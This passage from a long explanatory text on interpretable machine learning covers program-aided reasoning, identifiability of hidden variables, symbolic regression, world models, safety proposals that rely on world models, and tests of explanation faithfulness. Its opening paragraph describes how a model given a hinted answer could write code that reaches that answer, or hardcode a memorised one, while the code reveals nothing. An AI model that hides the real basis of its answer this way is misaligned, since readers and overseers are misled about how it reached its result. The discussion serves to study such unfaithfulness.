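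The guarantee applies only after the model has written the program. If the prompt had hinted that the answer was 320, the model might have written `(minutes_rob + 40) * 2`, which adds the 40 minutes before doubling and gives 320. The interpreter would run this as reliably as the correct version, and nothing in the code would reveal the hint. A model that had seen the problem in training could even write `answer = 280`. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation from question to program remains opaque. The hint experiments suggest that this opacity matters, though they tested ordinary chains rather than programs.

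The plain-language parts aren't guaranteed to be accurate either. The interpreter skips comments, and Lyu and colleagues did not force them to match the code, so a comment could describe doubling first when the line below it adds first. Variable names also don't affect the answer. The interpreter would still return 280 if `minutes_rob` were called `a`. Yet many readers will rely on the names and comments because those are the only parts they understand. Anyone building a system for such readers would need to test whether the comments match the code.

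*Logic-LM* (2023), which translates logic puzzles for a solver, describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the translation is correct. This combines two requirements: that the written reasoning produces the answer, and that it is correct. A wrong program still accurately shows how the system got its answer, which can be useful. When Lyu and colleagues asked people to check the reasoning behind correct answers, the reviewers approved more than 90% of it in mathematics but only 66.7% for general-knowledge questions. In one case, their system correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests, but a reader could see that one of its written steps had placed Afghanistan and India inside Pakistan.

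If a lender has the language model write a new program for each applicant, each refusal can follow from its own code, but the model could apply a strict income rule in one district and a lenient one in another. The lender can avoid this by having the model write a single program, checking it, and running it unchanged for everybody. The program itself is then a readable model, like a scoring system, and an applicant can check the decision without knowing why the language model wrote the program.

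## Learning the structure of the world: hidden variables, equations and programs

A lender's program can show exactly how it reached each decision without showing why people default. Some designers therefore build models to show structure: the hidden variables behind the data, the equation that connects them, or the rules by which a situation changes. The main obstacle is that different structures can produce exactly the same data. A structure is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits the data and some stated assumptions, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the variables.

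### Why pictures alone cannot reveal their hidden causes

Suppose a computer draws pictures of a disc. Two hidden numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, set its size and brightness, and the computer picks each independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A learner that sees only the pictures might recover these two numbers. It might also arrive at

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

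which are the original axes turned by 45 degrees. Both new numbers have mean 0 and variance $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Their covariance is $(1-1)/2 = 0$, which for variables that are jointly normal means they are independent. The pair $(u_1, u_2)$ therefore has exactly the same distribution as $(z_1, z_2)$. A second drawing program could start from $u_1$ and $u_2$, turn them back, and produce the same pictures equally often. But raising $u_2$ alone makes the disc both larger and brighter. No number of pictures can show which pair the computer used.

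Choosing another distribution does not help. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that any two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways without changing their joint distribution. In these mixtures, every new variable depends on every old one almost everywhere.

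For example, suppose two independent causes are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rotating them directly would move the corners of the square they fill, so we can first convert each to a normal variable with the same rank, then rotate, then convert back. The point (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), rotates to (0.71, 0.71), and returns as (0.76, 0.76). The resulting variables are again independent and evenly spread, but each now mixes both causes.

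The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible source of data without further assumptions, but real pictures may have some special structure that a suitable method could exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested this on seven sets of pictures whose true factors they knew, including simple shapes, cars and toys. They compared six methods for learning *disentangled* representations, in which each number tracks a single factor. All six compress a picture into ten numbers and rebuild it from them, with a penalty meant to keep the numbers from duplicating or mixing factors. The team trained each method on each set with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts per strength, producing more than 12,000 models.

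The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. A developer who does not know the true factors also has no good way to pick out the successful runs, because no measure that works without labels, including the error in the rebuilt pictures, reliably identified them. Settings that had scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59% of the time.

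For each picture, these models give a range of likely values for each number. The penalties generally made random draws from these ranges less correlated. But researchers normally use the middle of each range, and for most methods the middles became more correlated as the penalty grew.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

The problem is a version of *independent component analysis*, or ICA, which is used to separate mixed recordings into their sources. If two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices. ICA can recover the voices if they are independent and not normally distributed. Pictures mix their causes nonlinearly, so assuming independence is no longer enough to recover them.

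*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) restores identifiability with an *auxiliary variable*, which is extra information about each observation, such as its recording time. The sources need to be independent only among observations with the same value of this variable. Suppose the disc's size has variance 4 on weekdays and 1 at weekends, while its brightness always has variance 1. Size and brightness, the true axes, are uncorrelated all week. The rotated pair is uncorrelated at weekends but has covariance $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ on weekdays, so a method that knows the day of each observation can rule it out.

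To use this information, Hyvärinen and colleagues train a network to distinguish observations paired with their real times from observations paired with shuffled times. The network can succeed only by detecting what changes over time. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) notes that a second view of the same object can be used in place of time.

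*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that these guarantees require the auxiliary variable to change the sources' distributions in sufficiently diverse ways, and that the original proofs hold only as the amount of data grows without limit. The proofs therefore do not establish whether 1,000 observations are enough. They also leave the order of the sources undetermined and allow each source's values to be transformed separately, so a learner might return the cube of the disc's size, or its size on a reversed scale. This does not affect a count of the causes, but it matters when testing whether doubling one of them doubles the effect. A person also still has to work out that the variable represents size.

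Sparsity can replace the auxiliary variable. Suppose size affects only the first two of four sensors and brightness only the other two, making four links. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two variables that each affect all four sensors, making eight links. A learner that looks for the fewest links will prefer the true axes. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves results of this kind for sources that are independent in the ordinary sense. Under some conditions, the recovered values differ from the true ones only by a linear change of scale, so when a recovered value doubles, the true value has doubled too. But in a system where every cause affects every sensor, the preference for few links could lead the learner to the wrong axes.

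Hidden variables are often not independent. Heating the gas in a sealed container, for instance, raises its pressure. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover hidden variables that may cause one another, usually with the help of interventions. Turning a dimmer changes the disc's brightness but not its size, whereas it changes both rotated variables. If each experiment is known to affect only one cause, a learner can reject the rotated pair.

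What the learner can recover then depends on which experiments have been done. If the disc's position also varies between pictures and nobody has changed size or position separately, the learner may still mix the two. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) describes the general result that the available interventions determine a set of equivalent answers, which the data cannot distinguish. Its method avoids part of the problem by taking as given which variables cause which and where each intervention acts, and concentrates on estimating the variables from limited, noisy data.

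All of these assumptions have to come from knowledge of the subject. A builder who reports hidden variables should state the assumption that made them unique, because a model based on a false assumption can fit the data just as well.

### Searching for a formula

When scientists can measure the relevant variables, they can look for the equation that connects them. In ordinary regression, they choose the form of the equation and fit its numbers to the data. *Symbolic regression* searches for the form as well.

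The search has to weigh accuracy against length, because a long enough formula can fit almost anything. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely used program that writes each formula as a tree of operations, variables and constants. By default, it measures complexity by counting the tree's parts, so $x + 3.2$ has a complexity of 3. Users can change the measure, because a function that looks simple to a particle physicist may be unfamiliar to a fluid dynamicist.

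PySR searches for formulas by artificial evolution. It starts with 40 separate populations of 1,000 random formulas each. It repeatedly picks 12 formulas from a population, usually selects the best, makes a small random change to a copy, and replaces the oldest formula in the population with that copy. Occasionally it swaps parts between two formulas. From time to time it simplifies every formula, adjusts the constants to fit the data, and moves some formulas between populations. It does not simplify after every change because a useless formula can be a step toward a useful one. For example, $x \times x - x \times x$ equals 0, but one more change could turn it into $x \times x - x \times y$.

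PySR reports the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun to the length of its year, makes a good illustration. Let $a$ be the distance in multiples of the Earth's and $T$ the period in years, and allow only addition, multiplication and square roots. For the six planets Kepler knew, the best formulas are:

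| Complexity | Formula | Typical error (years) |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | $T = a$ | 8.6 |
| 3 | $T = 2.84a$ | 2.1 |
| 4 | $T = a\sqrt{a}$ | less than 0.01 |

Longer formulas can reduce the error only slightly. The sudden drop in error at a complexity of 4 suggests that $a\sqrt a$ is more than a convenient approximation, though the curve doesn't show why planets follow it. A readable formula can be wrong. Gambhir and colleagues point out that Newton's law of gravitation would be just as interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational constant.

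A random search may miss the drop. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) compared PySR and four other programs with a method that tries every formula up to a given complexity. The data consisted of 100,000 noiseless points from a function of one variable. The exhaustive search found a large drop in error at a complexity of 7, with the formula

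$$y = 0.3989 \times 0.6065^{\,x^2}$$

These constants are almost exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and $1/\sqrt e$, which makes the formula the bell curve. None of the five other programs found it at that complexity, although one found a longer version at complexity 11. As with decision trees, only an exhaustive search can prove that no better short formula exists, and the number of possibilities grows too fast for this to work on long formulas.

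Researchers also struggle to measure how often these methods find the right equation. The same law can have many equivalent forms of similar length, and *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) shows that automatic checks sometimes fail to recognise them. Language models may also remember a famous equation instead of finding it in the data. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) therefore uses 239 problems that are either known laws rewritten in unfamiliar forms or newly invented. The best system it tested solved 31%. On the 128 invented problems, *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) found that every method it compared recovered the correct form in fewer than 10% of cases. Later systems may do much better, but a formula's close fit to the data is weak evidence that it has the right form.

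### Recovering the law of gravitation

Symbolic regression is too slow to apply directly to a system with many interacting parts. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) first trained a neural network to simulate the solar system, then searched for a formula to describe one part of the network.

They used the positions and velocities of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, at half-hour intervals over 30 years. The network had a fixed layout. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, a small network took their separation and one adjustable number for each body, and calculated a three-dimensional "interaction". The model added up all the interactions on a body and divided the total by that body's number to get its acceleration:

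$$\text{acceleration of body } i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j \ne i} \text{interaction}(i,j)$$

This is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, with $v_i$ in place of the mass. The team also built in the third law by making the interaction of $j$ on $i$ the opposite of the interaction of $i$ on $j$. They did not give the model the bodies' masses or how the interaction depended on distance.

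After training, the model's predicted accelerations had an error of about 0.2%. PySR then tested more than 100 million formulas for the interaction, using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The formula with the best balance of accuracy and complexity was

$$\vec F = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec r$$

Here $\vec r$ is the separation between two bodies and $r$ is its length. Since $\vec r / r$ gives only a direction, the size of the force is $GM_1M_2/r^2$, which is Newton's law.

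The formula predicted the orbits better than the network it came from, so Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again. This cut the average error in the masses from 9.1% to 1.6%. Rudin's objection to imperfect explanations does not apply here, because the team no longer needed the opaque model.

Some masses remained inaccurate, and more computing power would not fix this. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, because a heavier body is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move. Its mass can therefore be inferred only from its effect on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, so their masses are barely identifiable from the data. The overall scale of the masses is not identifiable at all, so the team set the Sun's mass to 1 and measured the others relative to it.

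Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the method needed Newton's other two laws, spherical symmetry, and helpful choices of coordinates and units. They also knew the answer in advance. The experiment shows that a model with the right parts can yield a correct law from real observations, but a scientist studying an unknown system would have to guess those parts. The researchers recommend treating the formulas as a short list of candidates for further experiments.

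### Accurate orbits without the law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary transformer, without those built-in parts, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million parameters and learned to predict the next token in a sequence giving the positions of the Sun and planets. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

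They then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. If it had already represented something like Newton's law, a little extra training should have been enough. Instead, its predicted forces were poor. When the team ran symbolic regression on the predictions for five samples of solar systems, each sample gave a different formula. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which does not depend on distance at all. As a control, they gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law every time, so the search method was not to blame.

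However, the control had an advantage because it received the planets' masses directly. The transformer had little information about those masses, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit and Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another. This difference may explain part of the error in the forces, but it does not easily explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

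They also developed a more general test that does not require looking inside the model. They briefly trained the model on many small, made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the true state of the system. If the model uses that state, it should give similar answers for similar states. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different solar systems and different answers for similar ones.

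An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that models can learn which next moves are legal instead of the exact state of the board. A model that had learned to predict legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Ordinary training had rewarded the model only for predicting moves, which doesn't require distinguishing between boards that allow the same ones.

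In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to its input. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions the model could see.

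In a model given 100 past positions, weighted sums of the internal values gave the dimensions of each orbit's ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect, but gave the force with an $R^2$ of only about 0.9. In a model given just two positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian, because it continues a curve, and the second Newtonian.

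The second result is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$r_{\text{next}} \approx 2r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{before}} + (\Delta t)^2 \times \text{acceleration}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The only other thing a model needs for an accurate prediction is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. A model given only two positions could hardly predict well without calculating something equivalent. The researchers had therefore supplied much of the physics by assuming that earlier positions do not matter. They also had to know about forces to look for them, and finding a quantity inside a model does not prove that the model uses it.

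The 100-position model predicted orbits more accurately, because a long record helps average out noise. A builder who chose by accuracy alone would therefore choose the model without the force. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian model to perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they describe this as speculation.

### World models written as programs

Many systems change according to rules that no short equation can express. A door may open only for someone with a key, for example. A *world model* predicts what will happen next, often given an action, and an agent can use it to try out plans before acting. Most world models are neural networks, but a designer can have a language model write one as a program:

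```
def next_position(x, action, walls):
    if action == "right" and (x + 1) not in walls:
        return x + 1
    return x
```

A reader can see from this code that walls block movement to the right, and can test it on situations that have never occurred.

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) introduced an agent that learns such programs by acting. A language model writes Python code for how the world changes and what earns a reward, and revises the code when it doesn't match what the agent has experienced. The program must also be optimistic, meaning that at least one plan would lead to a reward if the program were right. Suppose an agent has only ever seen a closed door with treasure behind it. "The door never opens" and "the door opens with a key" both fit what it has seen, but only the second offers a way to reach the treasure. Optimism therefore gives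 the agent a reason to fetch the key and try it, which is the kind of intervention that can show which structure is right.

On simple grid worlds and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than standard reinforcement learning with neural networks. It could also adapt to a new environment by editing its old program. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the language model builds the simulation but does not have to run it, so using the finished program takes little compute.

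#### Many small programs instead of one

One program for a whole world soon becomes hard to write. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use hundreds of small programs, called experts, each of which covers one rule. The model combines their predictions by multiplication:

$$p(\text{next}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is expert $i$'s probability for an outcome and $\theta_i$ is its weight. Suppose one expert predicts that pressing "left" moves a character left, and gives probabilities of 0.8 for left, 0.1 for staying put and 0.1 for right. Another predicts that a wall stops the character, and gives the same outcomes probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. If their weights are 1 and 2, the products are $0.8 \times 0.05^2 = 0.002$ for left, $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.081$ for staying put and $0.1 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00025$ for right. Dividing each product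 by their sum gives a 97% chance that the character stays put. An expert whose rule does not apply gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no effect. Training adjusts the weights to fit the observations and deletes experts whose weights are very low.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, with a demonstration of less than a minute from each. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must climb ladders and avoid a moving skull to collect a key. An agent that planned with PoE-World's program collected the key in five of nine attempts, and in four of nine on a rearranged level it had never seen. WorldCoder never collected it, and neither did a standard reinforcement learning agent after 20 million steps. At Pong, PoE-World lost by 12 points on average and WorldCoder lost by 17, while the standard agent won by 17 after 20 million steps.

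The programs partly explain these results. WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines, let the player fly around the screen, and let it fire bullets, an ability the game does not have. PoE-World's had more than 4,000 lines and correctly limited the player to platforms and ladders. Anyone can read one of its experts, but the prediction depends on how hundreds of them combine, so the whole model is hard to follow in the same way as a very large decision tree. The model was also not especially accurate. On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, it predicted the whole next scene correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

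Both methods learned from objects that another program identified in each frame, and the team had to correct that program by hand for both games. The code therefore describes how objects move but not how the system recognised a skull, much as a concept bottleneck leaves its encoder opaque.

#### Later program models

Several groups have tried to extend these methods to worlds that are harder to model. *PatchWorld* (2026) handles worlds that the agent cannot see all at once. Its program tracks what is probably true out of sight, and a repair process changes the code whenever it finds an observation that the program gets wrong. *Schema* (2026) keeps the language model fixed and stores everything the agent learns as revisions to a program, so a reader can inspect each revision and replay earlier events with it.

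*VisualPatchWorld* (2026) addresses the problem that Vafa's team found in neural networks. A program can also predict the next moment well but describe the wrong kind of motion. Gravity moves a ball so little in a hundredth of a second that a program without gravity would be nearly right. VisualPatchWorld first runs experiments to choose between several general forms of program, then fits the numbers in the chosen form, judging them by predictions many steps ahead. Researchers supply the small set of forms for each environment, so the system can find the correct one only if it is among them.

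A program that passes such tests can be very reliable. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports programs that matched the true environment exactly, without the errors that build up over many steps in learned models. Planning with these programs worked as well as planning with the real rules, whereas planning with a model that predicted events that did not occur was worse than planning with no model. But the 7-billion-parameter language model that wrote the programs failed when more than about eight rules interacted, though much larger models may handle more.

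According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), programs are easy to verify and reuse but each environment needs a new one, while neural networks can imitate a wide range of situations but are hard to check. *Code World Model* (2026) combines the two. A coding agent keeps the state of an imaginary world in a program, and a neural network turns that state into video. The world's rules can therefore be inspected, even though the network that produces the video is opaque.

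If the rules of an environment already exist as code, a system doesn't need to learn them. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives coding agents an environment's source code and has them write a program that acts in it. This works for games and simulators, but there is no source code for borrowers or patients, so a model of them has to be inferred from data and is subject to all the problems of identifiability.

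### Safety proposals that depend on a world model

Some researchers want to use explicit world models to make powerful AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2024, proposes three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The people in charge could then rely on the AI system without understanding it, as long as they trusted these three components, which is easier if the components are readable.

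Such a proof covers the real world only as far as the world model is correct. Suppose the verifier proves that a plan has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a certain harm in the model. If the model's probabilities for events can be wrong by up to $\delta$, then

$$P(\text{harm in reality}) \le 0.001 + \delta$$

With $\delta$ at 5 percentage points, the guarantee is only that the risk is below 5.1%, however careful the proof. The proof provides no information about $\delta$, which has to come from tests of the model against the world. For example, the player can fly in WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge, so a verifier could have used that program to prove that the player can cross any gap safely.

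Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the proposal, and colleagues describe a related plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have a world model that generates causal theories to explain observations, and an inference machine that answers questions using those theories. It would not pursue goals in the world. Its designers would restrict its output to the best estimate of a probability, such as the chance that a proposed action will cause harm, so that it could not choose answers to influence what happens.

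Considering several theories is useful because data often cannot single out one. Suppose two theories explain past observations equally well, but one predicts a 1% chance of harm from a new action and the other predicts 41%. A system that weighted them equally would estimate 21%, while one that had settled on the first theory would estimate 1%. Averaging helps only if the system has generated the second theory, and it hides the disagreement unless the system also shows the theories.

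The plan does not guarantee that people could read those theories. *AI and World Models* (2026), a commentary on the proposal, notes that Bengio plans to use neural networks for both the world model and the inference machine in the short term. The commentary proposes an "Engineer AI" that would design devices, prove them safe, and submit the proofs to checks that do not rely on AI. It concedes that this system would also need a world model and share many of Scientist AI's difficulties.

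In Vafa's orbit experiment, a neural network predicted orbits almost perfectly but gave useless answers about forces, and a world model that is a neural network could fail in the same way. Safety questions usually concern actions nobody has taken before, and accuracy on past observations is poor evidence about what those actions would do. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that mistakes can enter at other stages, such as observation, planning or execution, and can persist when the system learns from the results.

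Programs are easier to check, but the successful ones describe games and other small environments whose rules people wrote. A guarantee about an AI system that gives medical advice or runs a power grid would need a model of patients, operators and equipment, and evidence that the model includes everything that could cause the specified harm.

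## Testing whether the displayed reasons are real and usable

A displayed reason may be false, or it may be true and still help nobody. The builder should test whether the reason is true of the system before testing whether it helps people, because a false explanation does more harm if it is easy to understand.

### Predicting a change, then making it

For a given case, a tester uses only the explanation to predict how much the output should change if one of the displayed reasons changed. The tester records the prediction, changes that reason, runs the model again and compares the result with the prediction. This checks Guide Labs' agreement condition.

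Suppose that, according to an explanation, an applicant's record of missed payments added 1.2 to the score for refusing a loan. The tester deletes the record, expecting the score to fall by 1.2, but it falls by only 0.4. The error of 0.8 exceeds the lender's tolerance of 0.05, so the explanation fails the test.

The failure doesn't show what went wrong. The explanation may simply be mistaken, or the model may have found the same information elsewhere. Suppose the payment record supports a contribution of 1.2, late fees on the applicant's bank statements support 0.8, and the model uses whichever is larger. Deleting the record then leaves the 0.8 from the fees. The table compares what happens with the predictions of two explanations, one that gives the record all the credit and one that divides the credit using Shapley values:

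| Deleted | Actual fall | Predicted, all credit to record | Predicted, credit divided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment record | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Late fees | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

No explanation that gives each fact a fixed number of points can predict all three results, because the record would need 0.4 points and the fees none, but the two together would need 1.2. The lender has to tell the applicant that either fact can take the place of the other, and a tester who deleted only one fact at a time would not discover this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem inside neural networks, where one pathway can take over when a researcher disables another, so a removal test can miss a real cause.

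The tester also has to decide how to combine the results. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced a measure called infidelity, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes:

$$\text{infidelity} = \text{average of } \big(\hat\Delta\ell - \Delta\ell\big)^2$$

Over these three tests, infidelity is 0.21 when the record gets all the credit and 0.11 when the credit is divided. The divided version seems better by this measure, although it gets two of the three predictions wrong and the other version gets only one wrong. A lender that reports an average should also report how often the explanation missed the tolerance and the size of its largest miss.

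### Sufficiency and necessity

Many explanations list the important facts without giving numbers, so they don't predict how much the model's output would change if a fact changed. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that highlight the words behind a decision, tests such lists in two ways. The *sufficiency* test keeps only the displayed facts and checks whether the model still gives nearly the same answer. The *necessity* test, which the benchmark calls comprehensiveness, removes the displayed facts and checks whether the model becomes much less confident.

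A reason can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the late fees now count for as much as the payment record, and the applicant has also just started a new job. The model gives a 90% probability of default with all the facts and 10% with none of them. Two explanations each name one reason:

| Displayed reason | Probability with only this fact | Probability without this fact |
|---|---:|---:|
| Payment record | 70% | 90% |
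| New job | 30% | 70% |

The payment record does better on sufficiency, because keeping only the record lowers the probability by 20 points, while keeping only the job lowers it by 60. The job does better on necessity, because removing it lowers the probability by 20 points, while removing the record doesn't change it.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of the criteria infidelity, sufficiency and necessity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the right test depends on what the explanation claims. For example, "Your payment record was enough to make you a high risk" is a claim about sufficiency, while "You would have been a lower risk in your old job" is about necessity. The second is more useful to an applicant deciding what to change.

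The comparison also has to suit the claim. The official commentary on American credit rules gives two examples of how a lender can choose the main reasons for a refusal. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for payment history and 8 for income. People who only just passed average 14 for payment history and 15 for income, so the applicant's larger shortfall is in income. All applicants average 20 and 12, so by that comparison the larger shortfall is in payment history. Both statements are true, but the applicant needs to know which comparison the lender used.

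An explanation can also do well on both tests by listing the whole input, because keeping all of it leaves the model's output unchanged and removing all of it takes away all the evidence. Testers should therefore compare explanations of the same length and include some that pick facts at random, as *ERASER* does.

### Realistic changes

All of these tests can violate Guide Labs' validity condition. An applicant with ten late fees and no missed payments may not exist, so the model's score for such an applicant may mean little. The tester can instead use values from real applicants who are similar in other respects. But those applicants will usually have few late fees as well as few missed payments, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

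The better test depends on the question, as with the two versions of Shapley values. An applicant who starts paying on time will improve both records, so the realistic test, which changes both together, predicts what will happen to the score. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses late fees at all has to change them alone, and should treat a surprising result with caution because the altered input may be unlike the model's training data. Some researchers avoid this problem by retraining the model without the feature, but that tests a different model.

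### Random models and random labels

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, it found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining neural networks often make similar mistakes. In one demonstration, a simple classifier partly distinguished positive from negative film reviews using the internal values of a language model with random weights. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but the classifier could use traces of the words that remained in those values.

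The remedy is to run the same analysis on a model that cannot contain the claimed mechanism. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could memorise the training images, but there was no real connection between image and label to learn.

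Simple gradient maps and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a variant of GradCAM based on it failed. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network. Integrated gradients, the method Steerling-8B uses for its prompts, gave a less clear result. Its maps still showed the outline of the bird after much of the network had become random, but which pixels counted for or against the answer had changed completely, and someone judging by eye could easily have missed that change.

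An untrained model also gives a fairer baseline than pure chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for meaningful features in three language models, using a score on which 0.5 is chance. The trained Qwen 3.5-4B scored 0.80, but an untrained copy scored 0.61, so more than a third of the trained model's margin above chance did not depend on training. For interventions, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a closer control, comparing the effect of changing a labelled group of features with the effect of changing a random group of the same size from the same layers.

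Passing these controls shows that an explanation depends on what the model learned, but not that the explanation describes it correctly. The weight test is also nearly useless for a model that displays its own calculation, because changing the weights in that calculation automatically changes the display.

Schmalwasser and colleagues developed a more useful control for concept bottlenecks. They used drawings of objects with known shapes, colours and textures, and replaced the trained label predictor with one that applied the correct rule, such as that a red striped square belongs to a particular class. If the concept values match their names, accuracy should remain high after the replacement. One bottleneck had learned its concepts from very different pictures. Its accuracy was 100% with the trained predictor but only 21% with the correct rule, so the trained predictor must have been relying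 on something other than the concepts' stated meanings. Another bottleneck, trained on an object detector's labels, fell from 100% to 4%, close to the roughly 3% expected from guessing.

This control needs a known rule connecting concepts to answers, and diseases rarely have one. It can also miss bad concepts. A third bottleneck got only 70% of individual concept judgements right but still reached 99% accuracy on the answers with the correct rule, so builders should also check the concepts directly.

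### Whether people predict the model and notice its mistakes

An explanation that passes these tests may still not help anyone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two or eight features. The two-feature formula was easy to read. It added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The two models gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so the main difference was what people saw.

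In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though everyone would have done better on typical apartments by simply following the model.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model greatly overvalued it because the formula counted bathrooms regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The second experiment found the same with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

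In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and the difference in correcting mistakes disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but a message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms removed most of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the unusual apartment. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because people in the third experiment may have stayed close to their first estimates. A lender could still try both flagging unusual applications and having officers judge an application before they see the model's score.

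The participants were members of the public who used one simple model briefly, and experienced loan officers might do better. The researchers could see from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. Transparency therefore helped experts find the flaw in advance but did not help users notice the resulting errors, so a display may help an auditor even if it makes a loan officer's work worse.

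### Whether decisions improve

Explanations can help people catch more of a model's mistakes and still make their decisions worse overall. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 applications. Officers who see only its answers catch 40 of the mistakes but overrule 30 correct answers, which leaves 90 wrong decisions. Officers who also see its reasons catch 60 mistakes but overrule 60 correct answers, which leaves 100 wrong decisions.

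A test of decisions should therefore include people working alone, the model working alone, people who see only the model's answers, and people who also see its reasons. In the first two apartment experiments, people with a model did better than people without one on typical apartments, but worse than the model alone. On an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model did best. Comparing people who see only the answers with people who also see the reasons shows what the reasons add, which is why CW-Net's larger user study is better evidence than its smaller one.

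### Which kinds of complexity slow readers

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which features of a set of rules make it hard to use. The rules set out which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. The study recruited 900 people online but analysed only the roughly 370 who did well enough on practice questions and did not pause for too long, so the results describe people who could already follow such rules.

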